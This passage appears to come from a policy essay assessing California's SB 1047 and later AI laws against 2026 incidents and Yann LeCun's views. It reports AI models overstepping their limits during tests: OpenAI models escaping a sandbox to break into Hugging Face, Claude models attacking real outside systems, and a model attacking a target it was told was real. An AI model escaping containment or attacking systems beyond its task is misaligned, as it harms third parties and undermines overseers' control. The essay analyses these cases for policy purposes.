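| SB 53 | Failing to publish, report or follow its own framework | None | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Failing to disclose or report, or making false statements | None | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 813 | Nothing | None | 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 2028 |
| AB 1405 | Nothing | None | Registry due by 2029 |

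Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to have a compliance record, and that record is poor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported her remark and a state official's admission that the year's best-known AI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

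### Models that broke into real systems

That incident happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require a report because the law covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of this kind.

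Other cases followed. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but they had mistakenly been connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

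In October the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a Claude model had attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests, also with safeguards off. The institute said no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

These incidents count heavily against LeCun's forecast. The employees had named cyberattacks among the severe risks that might come soon, and within two years several companies' models were breaking into real organisations that no one had told them to target. *Trust but Verify* also calls once-hypothetical risks "serious, documented concerns".

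But none of the incidents came close to being a critical harm under SB 1047. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and no known loss approached $500 million. The OpenAI and UK tests also ran without the protections that ordinary users face. The incidents show that the models had much of the skill the employees worried about, but they provide little evidence about biological weapons, the other risk named in the letter.

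Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. He was probably right about reporting, assuming the models were expensive enough for the bill to apply. The enrolled text had no general exception for evaluations. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI could have disputed that the break-in increased the risk of a critical harm, but a cautious company would have reported it within the 72-hour limit.

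Liability would have been harder to establish, because the duty to assess a model's dangers before using it did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The Attorney General might have succeeded by arguing that a hacking test in a poorly isolated environment was not reasonable, or that the company had broken its own safety protocol.

The bill's audits might have helped more. Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from outside researchers whom OpenAI chose to let in, and who agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked. SB 1047 would have required an outside audit every year. Such an audit might not have prevented the break-in, since it can easily miss a fault in one test environment.

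A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

Newsom's position has changed considerably since he vetoed the bill. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, and *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived the bill's "kill switch" idea. The recommendations he released in November go further than SB 1047. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include baseline standards for all AI developers, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.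 The governor's summary includes no proposal to make developers pay for harm.

Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). Newsom's change of mind is weak evidence about the risk, because he was responding to public alarm as well as to the facts. But he had asked for empirical evidence in 2024, and by late 2026 he evidently thought he had enough to act.

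### Was the Binance theft a critical harm?

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered that month, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The loss was more than 12 times SB 1047's $500 million threshold, so at first sight the theft looks like the kind of disaster the bill anticipated.

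The size of the loss is the easiest part of the definition to satisfy, though even that is arguable. The clause on cyberattacks required $500 million of "damage", while the bill's penalty clause listed theft separately from harm to property, so a developer could have argued that theft is not damage. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because the owners lose the same amount either way.

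The attack also had to be on critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on California. A power grid clearly qualifies, but a cryptocurrency exchange probably does not, because most Californians would hardly notice if one stopped working for a week. The state could have argued that the collapse of a very large exchange might spread to banks and investors, but large losses to the exchange's customers around the world would not have been enough without a debilitating effect on California.

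Finally, a covered model had to conduct the attack or provide precise instructions for it. The security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* in November that the hijacked tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, the hackers could perhaps have managed without the tool, in which case the model behind it would not have "materially enabled" the theft. It would have done so if the tool gave them access they could not otherwise have obtained. The tool would also have had to run on a model large enough for the bill to cover.

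The state could also have invoked the bill's clause on models that act with little human oversight, which did not require an attack on infrastructure. The theft might have qualified under that clause if the hijacked tool had planned and carried out the transfers largely by itself. But the published accounts describe people running a long operation and using the tool for part of it.

The theft was therefore probably not a critical harm. It is also weak evidence against LeCun's forecast, because skilled hackers stole enormous sums from exchanges long before AI could help them much.

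### What LeCun has said since

LeCun has not changed his mind. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign, and Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation. LeCun told him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He added that they were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

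He left Meta soon afterwards and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he attacked the US government for blocking foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and compared this to banning the printing press. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so his objection was no longer only about open models.

In October 2026, LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, and called them "totally preventable". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his explanation: "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments.

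He is right that the companies had made serious mistakes and that OpenAI had told its models to hack, but OpenAI had not told them to break into another company. The UK institute's replay also suggests that better test environments would not solve the whole problem, since its model kept attacking after the researchers told it the target was real.

LeCun's explanation also fits badly with his case against SB 1047. In 2024 he thought the bill's supporters overestimated what AI would soon be able to do. By 2026 he was blaming companies for failing to contain models that could break into other businesses. If careful engineering would have prevented the break-ins, a legal duty to take reasonable care was a sensible response, since negligence law exists mainly to deal with preventable harm.

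LeCun explained his view more fully in Seoul on 12 October, according to the Korean-language report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said an AI takeover was science fiction and progress would come gradually, in one field after another. In his view, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

The exception for software is large, because most of the work in a cyberattack is writing and analysing software. SB 1047 covered harms such as someone blacking out a city with a model's help, so it did not depend on AI being about to take over the world. LeCun may well be right that no AI is about to do that.

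He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. But aircraft makers do not choose their own safety standards. Regulators must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, a stricter requirement than any in the enrolled bill.
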